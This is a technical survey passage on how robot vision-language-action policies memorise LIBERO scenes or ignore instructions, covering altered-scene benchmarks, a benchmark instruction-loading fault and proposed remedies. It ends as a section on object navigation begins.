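Many VLAs complete more than 90% of LIBERO's tasks after fine-tuning on its demonstrations. The test scenes have the same objects, instructions and surroundings as the demonstrations, and the objects start in almost the same places. A policy told to pick up a bowl can therefore succeed either by locating the bowl and steering the gripper to it or by recognizing the scene and repeating the movement from the demonstrations. The memorized movement fails once the bowl is somewhere else, and several groups have changed LIBERO's scenes to find out how much policies depend on memorization.

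### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on altered versions of LIBERO's tasks without retraining them. Each version changed one thing: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the layout of objects, the lighting, the textures of the table and room, the sharpness of the images, or the wording of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for five of the policies. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs several movements at once and adds a camera on the robot's wrist. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens.

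| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
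| Blur and fog | 19.3 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Wording | 26.8 | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 |

The camera changes were often large. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by 15° to 75°, or tilted it by 2° to 10°. A policy could fail from an unfamiliar angle because it can't interpret the image, so these drops don't show memorization by themselves. π0 and π0-FAST share a base model but differ by 50 points here, so web pretraining alone doesn't determine how well a policy copes with a new viewpoint.

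The drops in success rate when the starting pose changes are harder to blame on vision, because the objects stay where they were. Fei and colleagues changed the arm's joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which is at most about 29°. A policy that guides the arm by sight only has to approach the bowl from a different point. But if a policy outputs changes in the gripper's position, as OpenVLA does, and repeats a memorized series of them, a gripper that starts 5 cm too far left also ends up 5 cm too far left. An unfamiliar pose may also confuse the policy in other ways, so this test doesn't settle whether memorization is the cause either.

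In one part of the layout test, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene only slightly lowered the success of π0, π0-FAST and three other policies. In the other part, moving or turning the target lowered it a lot. Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies had learned where the target usually stands instead of what it is.

The wrist camera helped with changes in lighting and viewpoint, partly because Fei and colleagues moved only the other camera, which views the whole scene. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell to nearly zero. With only the scene camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. These policies may have memorized the approach and used the wrist camera to guide the final adjustment, but the wrist camera may also see enough of the table to guide the whole movement.

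Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, running 2,000 trials for each combination. If two changes each reduced its success rate to 80% of normal and didn't interact, both together would reduce it to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of normal. The measured success rate was consistently lower than this calculation predicts. A real kitchen usually differs from the training scenes in several ways at once, so scores for single changes probably overstate how well a policy would do there.

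### Moving, replacing and removing the target

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, compared the gripper's path in an ordinary LIBERO task with its path after they moved the target, removed it, or replaced it with an unrelated object. The paths were nearly identical, so the arm grasped at the usual spot even when the spot was empty. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the policy reached for the soup although the instruction still asked for the dressing.

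They then ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on all four LIBERO suites under five kinds of change, with 50 trials per task. In the position test, an object from the task swaps places with another object. The new-task test uses tasks that combine objects and actions from the demonstrations. The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 92% | 97% |
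| Colour, size or look of the object | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Reworded instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Different surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Swapped positions | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The figures for reworded instructions and new tasks are doubtful because of a fault described below. The figures for changes in appearance are sound, but they aren't evidence against memorization, because a memorized movement can still pick up a mug that has changed from red to blue if it is in the same place. Averaging all the columns therefore gives a flattering result. OpenVLA scores about 52% overall, though it completed no task in which objects swapped places.

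π0.5 rarely scored near its 21% average on any single task. With positions swapped in the Goal suite, it succeeded at least 88% of the time on four tasks and never on the other six. It may have found the moved objects in those four, or the swap may have left its usual movement usable.

### Why a memorized movement fits the demonstrations

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) attribute this failure to the LIBERO demonstrations, since the 50 for each task share almost the same layout. Training on them does not push a policy to separate what an object is from where it stands, however large the policy is.

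A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a robot learns to pick up a can that stands at either 0 cm or 20 cm along the edge of a table, and call the can's position x. One policy measures x in the picture and moves the gripper there. Another only judges how much the picture resembles the training picture with the can at 0 cm, and mixes the two movements it knows accordingly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(x − 10))
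destination = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 20

With the can at 0 cm, the memorizing policy has p = 0.99995 and moves the gripper to 0.001 cm. With the can at 20 cm, it moves the gripper to 19.999 cm. For practical purposes, the two policies fit the demonstrations equally well. If the can is placed at 8 cm, the first policy goes to 8 cm, but the memorizing policy has p = 0.88, so it moves the gripper to 2.4 cm and misses by 5.6 cm. With the can halfway, at 10 cm, the memorizing policy would also go to the right place, but only by luck.

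Slight variation in the demonstrations does little to prevent this. Suppose the can's position varies evenly by up to 1 cm on either side of each spot. A policy that always goes to the midpoint between the two spots has an average squared error of about 100.3. Learning which spot applies lowers the error to 0.3. About 99.7% of the possible improvement comes from telling the two scenes apart, and only 0.3% from seeing exactly where the can is.

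A gripper can also succeed when it is slightly off target. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues shifted the grasping point of a simple hand-written controller on two LIBERO-Object tasks. On one task, it succeeded in all ten trials without a shift, nine with a shift of 1 cm, five at 2 cm and none at 4 cm. A movement memorized for the middle of a narrow region would therefore often succeed throughout it.

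The same researchers found that LIBERO-Object's test scenes vary even less than its designers specified. Each task file gives the target a 5 by 5 cm region, but the benchmark's starting positions cover at most 1.9 cm of it. In six of the ten tasks, the target always starts in the same place. The ten targets occupy only two spots on the table, 22.1 cm apart, much like the can in the example.

Allada and colleagues gave their controller the task number and the average position of the task's objects, but no image or instruction. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials on the one task they tested this way. When they drew the target's position from the full declared region, it succeeded in 10 of 30. The same controller succeeded in all 30 when it received the true position, so the new positions weren't harder to reach. A controller can therefore score high on that task without seeing the scene, but the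 experiment doesn't show that any trained policy gets its score this way.

Trained policies seem to use visual input to some extent. Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO scenes that shift the target 7 to 35 cm in one of two directions along the table. It succeeded in every trial with no shift, in about 91% at 7 cm and in about 60% at 14 cm. At 28 cm it succeeded in 11% in one direction and 7% in the other, and at 35 cm it always failed. A policy that only replayed a movement would probably have failed at 7 cm, because the hand-written controller tolerated so little error. π0.5 apparently adjusts to what it sees when the target is near a familiar spot, but less reliably as the distance grows.

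A policy that keeps reaching for an empty spot resembles the mouse that kept going to the corner of the maze after the cheese had moved. The policy may have learned a proxy goal, such as closing the gripper at a certain place, or it may never have learned how to reach other places, which would be a capability failure. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether a little extra tuning would bring out the missing skill. A low score in a rearranged scene isn't enough to tell, so some of the failures in these benchmarks may have nothing to do with the goal.

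### Faults in the benchmark

Singh and Kanjilal describe a fault in how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions. For its reworded and new-task tests, the benchmark rewrites the instruction inside each task file. But its standard loader takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same, and the usual test programs pass that version to the policy. The policy therefore never receives the rewritten instruction. In the new-task test, the simulator checks for the new goal, so a policy fails even if it follows the old instruction perfectly.

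The fault affects two rows of the LIBERO-PRO table. With the usual test programs, the scores for reworded instructions are repeat scores on the original tasks and don't show that a policy understands paraphrases, and the near-zero scores for new tasks don't show that a policy ignores its instruction, because it didn't receive the new one. The other rows keep the original instruction, so the fault can't explain the failures with swapped positions. Zhou and colleagues also reported that a policy carried on as usual when the instruction was nonsense such as "xxx". If they entered the nonsense in the same part of the file, the policy may have received the original instruction there too.

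It isn't certain which published scores came from the faulty procedure, but π0.5's probably did. Singh and Kanjilal cite a re-evaluation posted in the benchmark's public issue tracker. With the instruction from the file name, π0.5 scored 0.54 overall, close to the published 0.53. With the correct instruction, its score for rewording stayed at 0.96, while its score for new tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.26, ranging from 0.10 on the Object suite to 0.53 on Spatial. Replacing the published new-task scores with these would raise π0.5's overall score from 0.53 to about 0.58. Singh and Kanjilal didn't repeat this test themselves, and their comparison doesn't include comparable corrected figures for OpenVLA or π0.

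Some of the scenes with shifted targets are also impossible to complete. At 35 cm in one direction, the target is out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other direction, four of the 35 cm scenes start with the basket off the table and another doesn't load. One of the 28 cm scenes has a misplaced basket too. These scenes make all policies look worse at long distances, but π0.5 also failed in every 35 cm trial that was possible.

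RoboVerse, a software project for running many robot benchmarks together, reports that all seven kinds of change take effect in its copy of LIBERO-Plus. This check doesn't show whether each research group's test program passes the new wording to the policy.

### What more varied training recovers

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT, already trained on all four suites, on more than 20,000 further demonstrations in altered scenes. They made these by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements after changing the camera, lighting, textures, image quality or wording, or adding objects, and kept the attempts that succeeded. Overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, but the gain varied widely:

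| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Blur and fog | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |

This pattern follows from how they made the data. A replayed movement remains correct when the camera moves, so the new demonstrations teach the policy to make the same movement for many different pictures. The demonstrations don't vary the arm's starting pose or the target's position, because automatic replay couldn't reliably produce successful movements for moved targets. The policy therefore got no practice adapting movements, and success from new starting poses remained low. The camera result also overstates how well the policy handles new angles, since the training angles differed from the test angles by only 5°.

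Singh and Kanjilal's method does change the movements. It cuts each demonstration into phases, such as approaching the can or placing it in the basket, and links each phase to the object involved. If the gripper was 3 cm to the left of the can at some moment and the can is then moved 15 cm to the right, the method moves that point of the gripper's path 15 cm to the right too. In their notation, T̃_e is the gripper's new pose (position and orientation), T_e its original pose, and T_o and T̃_o the object's original and new poses:

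T̃_e = T̃_o × T_o⁻¹ × T_e

The method rotates the path with the object in the same way. The researchers placed objects and furniture at random on the table, moved tasks into other LIBERO rooms, and added 20 paraphrases of each instruction. They kept only movements that completed the task in simulation, which left 132,610 demonstrations for training.

Their policy, RageVLA, also receives positions explicitly. A small network on top of a frozen DINOv3 encoder lists the objects in view with their locations, and a second network, trained from random weights, turns the list, the images and the instruction into movements. RageVLA has 0.21 billion parameters, against 3.3 billion for π0.5. The table compares the two models' LIBERO-PRO scores, averaged over the four suites.

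| Change | Varied in RageVLA's training? | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped positions | Yes | 21% | 59% |
| Different surroundings | Yes | 53% | 86% |
| New task in a familiar scene | Partly, by moving tasks to other rooms | 1%, or 26% with the correct instruction | 52% |
| Reworded instruction | Yes | 96%, possibly without rewording | 93% |
| Colour, size or look of the object | No | 96% | 72% |

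RageVLA did worse than π0.5 when appearance changed, the one factor its training data did not vary. It was also still weak in some rearranged scenes, scoring 36% on swapped positions in the Goal suite, slightly below π0.5.

Another test on LIBERO-Object shows that RageVLA acts on the positions it receives. The researchers left the camera images unchanged but gave each object in the list the location of another. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though the scenes had their original layouts, where a memorized movement would have worked. When the target was moved 28 cm in one direction, RageVLA still succeeded in 86.5% of trials, compared with 10.5% for π0.5. When it was moved the same distance in the other direction, RageVLA succeeded in 49.5%.

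The researchers changed the data and the policy's input together, so these results don't show that a VLA needs a list of object positions. π0.5 learned from the original demonstrations and might do much better if trained on the varied ones. RageVLA depends on the simulator's exact labels to learn positions, recognizes only LIBERO's objects, and has been trained with one random seed. It gives up much of the web knowledge that lets a VLA recognize a toy octopus. Singh and Kanjilal mention another approach that scored highly on moved objects, in which a language model writes a program for each task.

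Changing the training objective can help without any new demonstrations. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied world-action models, which are robot policies trained to predict future images as well as movements. They trained the policies to predict a frozen encoder's features of the future image instead of generating the image itself. With the same data and network design, one policy's success rate on a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus rose from 65.3% to 80.0%. A policy built on a vision-language model and trained the same way reached 81.1%. These totals combine all the kinds of change, so they don't show whether the policies became better at finding moved objects or only at coping with new views.

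Ordinary LIBERO scores would have barely shown such a difference. In another of their comparisons, the new objective raised success from 97.0% to 98.2% on LIBERO and from 55.3% to 64.5% on the LIBERO-Plus sample. A version of that policy with a randomly initialized backbone still reached 84.4% on ordinary LIBERO.

Movements can also become linked to the object in the demonstrations instead of its location. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot arm to rotate a carrot by 90° and to move a banana back by 5 cm. π0.5 performed almost perfectly on both tasks but failed when asked to rotate the banana. OTTER, a VLA with a frozen backbone, also failed, which suggests that protecting the pretrained features isn't enough.

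Their own policy, w²VLA, receives the location of the named object and the name of the skill as separate inputs. Its frozen image-text model compares the object's name with each patch of the image to map where the object probably is. During training, the researchers hid the detailed image features half the time so that the policy couldn't rely on the carrot's appearance to decide how to move. Of the three policies, only w²VLA transferred the skills reliably, including to objects absent from the demonstrations.

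## When the scene rather than the instruction picks the target

Moving the objects, as LIBERO-PRO does, changes both what a policy sees and how the arm has to move, so a failure may come from either. Target replacement leaves every object in place, so if a policy trained to put the ketchup in the basket still reaches for the ketchup when asked for the milk, an unfamiliar layout can't be the reason.

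### Asking for another object in the same scene

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this test on two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They used the ten scenes of LIBERO-Object, each with six objects in view. Pairing each scene with each of its objects gives sixty combinations. Ten are the original tasks, and the other fifty have a different target. Each object is the target of one of the ten training tasks, so the policies had practised picking up all of them, though not in every scene. The researchers also tested the two VLAs on a real robot in six scenes with the same six objects in different layouts.

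They recorded which object the arm clearly went for and, separately, whether it finished the task with that object. The table gives percentages of trials in which the instruction named a new object.

| Policy | Went for the new object | Finished with the new object | Went for the original object | Finished with the original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
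| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Every policy went for the new object less often than a policy picking one of the six objects at random, which would do so in about 17% of trials. The arms also carried out the wrong task competently. When π0.5 went for the new object in simulation, it finished the task about 88% of the time, so it had the necessary skill at least in those cases.

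Training a policy to predict future images didn't help, since FastWAM, which was trained this way, went for the original object more often than either VLA. VLAs had failed similarly in earlier tests, including the LangGap benchmark, that changed the instruction in a fixed scene. Fei and colleagues had also replaced the goal in some LIBERO-Plus instructions and concluded that policies tend to ignore language altogether, but further tests by Jiang and colleagues suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

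### What happens to the new name inside the policy

If a policy ignored language, it would do equally well with nonsense instructions. The researchers replaced the instructions with random sentences, like "Find the rusty umbrella and bring it to the volcano", and checked whether the policy still did the original task. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. These drops also show that the changed text reached the policy, which it did not in LIBERO-PRO's faulty new-task test.

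Replacing only the nouns had much less effect, and π0.5 still succeeded in 96.6% of trials on LIBERO-Object. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list of replaceable words didn't include "ketchup", "milk" or "stove". In an instruction to put the ketchup in the basket, only "basket" would be replaced.

Jiang and colleagues then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the target's name from the models' internal features at the instruction's tokens. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for both VLAs, before and after fine-tuning, so the features still encoded the new target's name. But a probe can succeed just by detecting the word "milk", so its accuracy doesn't show that the model has linked the word to the carton in the picture.

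An analysis of attention suggests that this link is weak. In one example, when the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the tokens naming the target still attended to the tomato sauce, and π0.5 picked it up. The researchers also estimated how much each type of input contributed to the action expert's calculations. The instruction's share for π0.5 was 26 to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and only 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The instruction can still affect performance when its share is small. On RoboTwin, random sentences cut π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%.

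Fine-tuning also changed how the features were organized. Before it, π0.5's instruction features for the sixty combinations clustered by target. Afterwards, those in the middle layers clustered mostly by scene. To measure the shift, the researchers broke the features into 12 recurring patterns and calculated how much of each pattern's variation only the scene or only the target could explain:

U_scene = R²_both − R²_target
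U_target = R²_both − R²_scene

Here R² is the share of the variation that a set of labels explains. If scene and target labels together explain 90% and target labels alone explain 30%, the scene's own contribution is 60%. In LIBERO-Object, the scene's contribution rose and the target's fell for all 12 patterns in every layer the researchers analysed from the second onward. They didn't alter these features to see whether the arm would change course, and they don't claim that the shift causes the failure.

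### Removing the instruction or the usual target

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first tested how well policies do on ordinary LIBERO with no instruction. The table shows success rates in percent, with the full-instruction rates first.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 / 83.2 | 98.4 / 98.2 | 97.9 / 10.0 | 94.5 / 85.0 |
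| π0 | 96.8 / 28.0 | 98.8 / 26.8 | 95.8 / 3.4 | 85.2 / 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 / 68.2 | 98.2 / 56.6 | 98.0 / 10.2 | 92.4 / 71.6 |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did as well on the Object suite as it did with one. On the Goal suite, it and π0.5 succeeded about 10% of the time, which is what a policy would get by always doing one of the ten tasks. π0 did much worse than π0.5 without an instruction, but a blank instruction is unfamiliar, so π0 doesn't necessarily follow language better.

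The researchers then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 alternative tasks that are possible in LIBERO's existing scenes. Some tasks involve objects that had only been in the background, and some involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers counted how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finished the task. OpenVLA-OFT touched it in 4.7% of trials, π0 in 28.8% and π0.5 in 30.8%. All three models completed the scene's original task far more often than the new one.

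In one set of 15 tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the policy had learned to pick up in that scene and kept the new instructions. π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the average for the three policies doubled from 20% to 40%. Many of the earlier failures therefore happened because the usual target was present, not because the policies lacked the skill. The remaining failures are harder to interpret, since the policies may not have known how to handle the requested object in its position.

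The same thing happened on a real robot. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups, plus one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When asked for the left cup, it went for the middle one in eight of ten trials. Another policy had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When given an instruction for only the apple, it often went on to add the banana.

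### Why training doesn't reward reading the instruction

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, use information theory to explain how training allows this. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. It is 0 when an outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated movement. H(a | v) is the uncertainty about the movement once the image is known, and H(a | v, ℓ) is what remains once the instruction is known too. The difference between them is the most that reading the instruction can improve the policy's predictions:

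H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The two differences are equal because each measures the information that the movement and the instruction share, given the image. Since entropy can't be negative, that shared information can't exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known.

If every demonstration in a scene has the same instruction, H(ℓ | v), the entropy of the instruction given the image, is 0. A policy that ignores the instruction can then fit the demonstrations as well as one that reads it, so the training loss does not favor reading it. If half the demonstrations in a scene ask for the milk and half for the ketchup, H(ℓ | v) is 1 bit before the arm moves. Once the arm is heading for the milk, though, the image shows which one was requested, so even in this dataset the instruction is mainly useful in the early frames of each demonstration.

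To measure this uncertainty, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a random frame. On LIBERO-Object, the remaining entropy was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is practically zero. Ten equally likely instructions would give about 2.3 in the units such classifiers normally use. On their own pick-and-place dataset, which has 75 instructions and varied scenes, the entropy was 0.072. This is much higher but still small, probably in part because many frames show the arm already approaching or holding the target.

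The argument shows that a policy can ignore the instruction and still fit the training data almost as well, but not that training must produce such a policy. As in the toy example with the coin, the starting weights can determine which of two equally well-fitting solutions training reaches, so a pretrained backbone might favour following the instruction. The target-replacement results suggest that this preference, if it exists, is usually too weak to survive fine-tuning on LIBERO.

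### How pooled datasets tie tasks to scenes

LIBERO is small, but large robot datasets have a similar problem. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. They compared the first image and the instruction of each episode across 27 of its sub-datasets. The images within each sub-dataset were far more alike than those in the collections used to train vision models, and the sub-datasets barely overlapped. A policy can therefore use the table or the camera angle to identify the laboratory that recorded the data, and that narrows down the likely task.

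Their mathematical model uses a relevant factor u, such as the object to pick up, and an irrelevant factor w, such as the camera angle. The two are unrelated within each sub-dataset, but they can become related when the sub-datasets are pooled. For two equally large sub-datasets with no values in common, the strength of the relation, from 0 to 1, is

Ī(u, w) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of both factors in both sub-datasets. Suppose each laboratory used one object and one camera angle. C is then 0 and the relation is 1, so the angle fully predicts the object. If each used four objects and four angles equally often, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8, and the relation falls to 4/12, or about 0.33. Shared values weaken it further. The model gives an upper limit of

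Ī(u, w) ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − S)

where S measures the overlap, from 0 for none to 4 when every value appears in both sub-datasets. With C = 8 and S = 2, the limit is 0.2, and with complete overlap it is 0.

In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task in one sub-dataset. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

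They then tested the model's predictions on LIBERO-Spatial by training policies on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of camera angles and object positions. They evaluated the policies with the camera angles of one set and the object positions of the other. When the sets had little variety, the policies did the task that matched the camera angle. They relied on the angle less when each set had more variety or when the two sets were more alike. This held even for π0, which was already trained on large robot datasets.

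More variety doesn't always help, however. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero in the mixed tests. The extra angles only gave the policy more cues for identifying the task.

### Subtracting what the policy would do without the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the trained policy unchanged. At each step, they calculate one movement with the instruction, a_ℓ, and one from the image alone, a_0. The robot then carries out

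a = a_0 + ω(a_ℓ − a_0)

where ω sets how much weight the instruction gets. Suppose the ketchup is on the left and the milk on the right. Without an instruction, the policy moves 4 cm to the left. Told to fetch the milk, it still moves 2 cm to the left. The instruction has therefore shifted the movement 2 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the result is −4 + 1.5 × 2 = −1, still 1 cm to the left. With ω = 3 it is 2 cm to the right, towards the milk. If the instruction doesn't change the movement at all, there is nothing to amplify.

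The image-only movement can come from the same policy with a blank instruction or from a second policy trained without language. The table shows average results on LIBERO-CF, in percent.

| Policy | Guidance | Did the task in the instruction | Did the scene's usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Same policy, blank instruction | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Separate image-only policy | 2.1 | 41.0 |
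| π0 | None | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0 | Same policy, blank instruction | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| π0 | Separate image-only policy | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | None | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| π0.5 | Same policy, blank instruction | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5 | Separate image-only policy | 21.7 | 36.2 |

With the separate policy, π0.5 did the usual task 24.7 points less often but the requested one only 8.5 points more often. Guidance stopped the wrong behaviour more often than it produced the right one. Raising ω too far also makes the movements less accurate. The researchers chose its value for each model by comparing results, apparently on the same benchmark, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

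On the real robot, guidance raised success by 17.2 points on average, but it still failed on the three identical cups. When asked for the left one, π0.5 went for the middle cup in seven of ten trials with guidance, compared with eight without it. The separate policy nearly doubles the memory needed, and either version of guidance takes about 130 milliseconds per chunk of movements instead of 80. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks.

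### Separating possible movements from requested ones

Xu and colleagues change the policy itself. Their method, BayesVLA, splits it into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_p(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a)

The first factor, the prior, estimates which movements make sense in the scene, without using the instruction. The second, the likelihood, scores how well each movement fits the instruction. Suppose the prior gives 70% to grasping the ketchup and 10% each to the milk, the butter and the soup. If the instruction is to grasp the milk, the likelihood might be 0.9 for the milk and 0.01 for each of the others. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 0.09 for the milk, 0.007 for the ketchup and 0.001 each for the other two, so the milk gets about 91% of the total.

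For grasping, the prior is AnyGrasp, a pretrained model that proposes ways to grip whatever is in view. A small network then picks one of these grips by using CLIP features to compare them with the instruction. For movements after the grasp, the researchers train a generator on images and movements alone, freeze most of it, and add new layers that take in the instruction. They train the two stages on different halves of the data so that the new layers can't succeed by copying what the prior has memorized.

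On the LIBERO-PRO test that asks for a different object, BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of trials on the Object suite, against a reported 1% for π0.5. But in a re-evaluation that Singh and Kanjilal cite, π0.5 also reached 10% on that suite when it received the correct instruction. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that BayesVLA follows new instructions better than π0.5.

The researchers' own pick-and-place simulation gives stronger support. It varies the objects, layouts and camera angles, so policies need the instruction even when the objects are familiar. The table compares success rates (%) from the BayesVLA tests and from *APT*, a later paper by some of the same researchers that uses the same benchmark design.

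| Policy | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, BayesVLA tests | 48 | 38 | 40 | 32 |
| BayesVLA | 84 | 56 | 60 | 46 |
| π0.5, APT tests | 84 | 70 | 86 | 50 |
| APT, backbone fine-tuned | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

π0.5 did so much better in the later tests that it matched or beat BayesVLA's earlier scores in every column. The two sets of tests may differ in training or other details, so the table doesn't show which policy is better. It does show that BayesVLA's large lead depends on how well the comparison model was trained.

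Some of the gain also comes from AnyGrasp, which is not biased toward any particular object in a LIBERO scene. A version that kept the split into two factors but had to learn grasping itself did much worse than the full method and slightly worse than π0.5. A version without the split or AnyGrasp did worse still and often failed to follow instructions even for familiar objects.

### Teaching movement before language

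*APT* applies the same idea to a single network. In the first stage, the backbone stays frozen and half of the action expert's layers learn to predict movements with the instruction hidden. In the second stage, the researchers insert the other half of the layers, reveal the instruction and train the whole expert. Each layer receives features from the backbone through an adjustable gate:

input to layer i + 1 = output of layer i + σ(w_i) × backbone features

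The function σ keeps the gate between 0 and 1, so training can introduce language input gradually without overwriting what the expert has already learned about movement.

In the pick-and-place simulation with the backbone protected from the expert's gradients, the extra stage raised success from 58% to 74% with new objects and from 40% to 90% with new containers. With the backbone fine-tuned along with the expert, it raised success from 56% to 84% with new objects and from 66% to 92% with new containers.

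The LIBERO-PRO results need the same correction as BayesVLA's. The best version of APT averaged 28% on new tasks across the four suites, barely above the 26% that π0.5 averaged with the correct instruction. On swapped positions, APT averaged 27%, against 21% for π0.5.

*APT* also reports scores for LangForce, a method that trains a policy's movements to depend more strongly on the instruction. LangForce averaged 21% on new tasks but only 7% on swapped positions. The training may have made the policy so sensitive to language that it adapted less well to visual input.

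Tests on real robots avoid the benchmark's flaw. In 80 pick-and-place trials with unfamiliar objects, some also with unfamiliar containers or surroundings, APT succeeded in 61 and π0.5 in 36. The researchers also gave both policies instructions that combined two tasks, such as packing items into a storage box and then putting a pepper on a plate. π0.5 nearly always failed, often by trying to put everything into the box. APT did much better, though it sometimes moved on before finishing the first task or chose a container that looked similar to the right one.

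### Breaking the link in the data

The other remedies work around demonstrations in which the scene predicts the task, but researchers can also change the demonstrations. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real robot with two objects, each filmed from its own camera angle. When they asked for one object with the camera at the other's angle, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the task that went with that angle.

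They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles. Success rose to 75%, and the policy stopped using the camera angle to choose the task. No new demonstration showed the original objects from the other angle, so the policy had apparently learned from the third object that the angle doesn't matter.

Editing the images can remove some misleading cues without new recordings. Using an image model to redraw each scene from the other camera angle raised success to 55%. In other experiments, digitally swapping objects between scenes also made the policy less likely to do the wrong task, both in simulation and on a real robot.

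A few demonstrations of the missing tasks help too. Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on four real-robot tasks that conflicted with the one it had mostly been trained on. It succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each and 22 with two. Adding guidance raised these numbers to 8, 20 and 30. Because the policy needed so little extra training, it probably already had most of the necessary skills, which is part of Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

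But nobody can record two demonstrations for every object a user might name in every kitchen. Image editing, like Hoftijzer and colleagues' wall-colour method for navigation, requires someone to know which cue is misleading. Xing and colleagues haven't tried their edits on the whole of Open X-Embodiment or identified which cues policies pick up from it.

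## Navigating to any named object with image-text models

The remedies for VLAs try to repair a policy's learned link between instructions and movements. A mobile robot searching a building for an object can partly avoid learning that link. Ordinary software can use CLIP or a similar image-text model to compare each camera image with the object's name, then steer the robot towards the best match.

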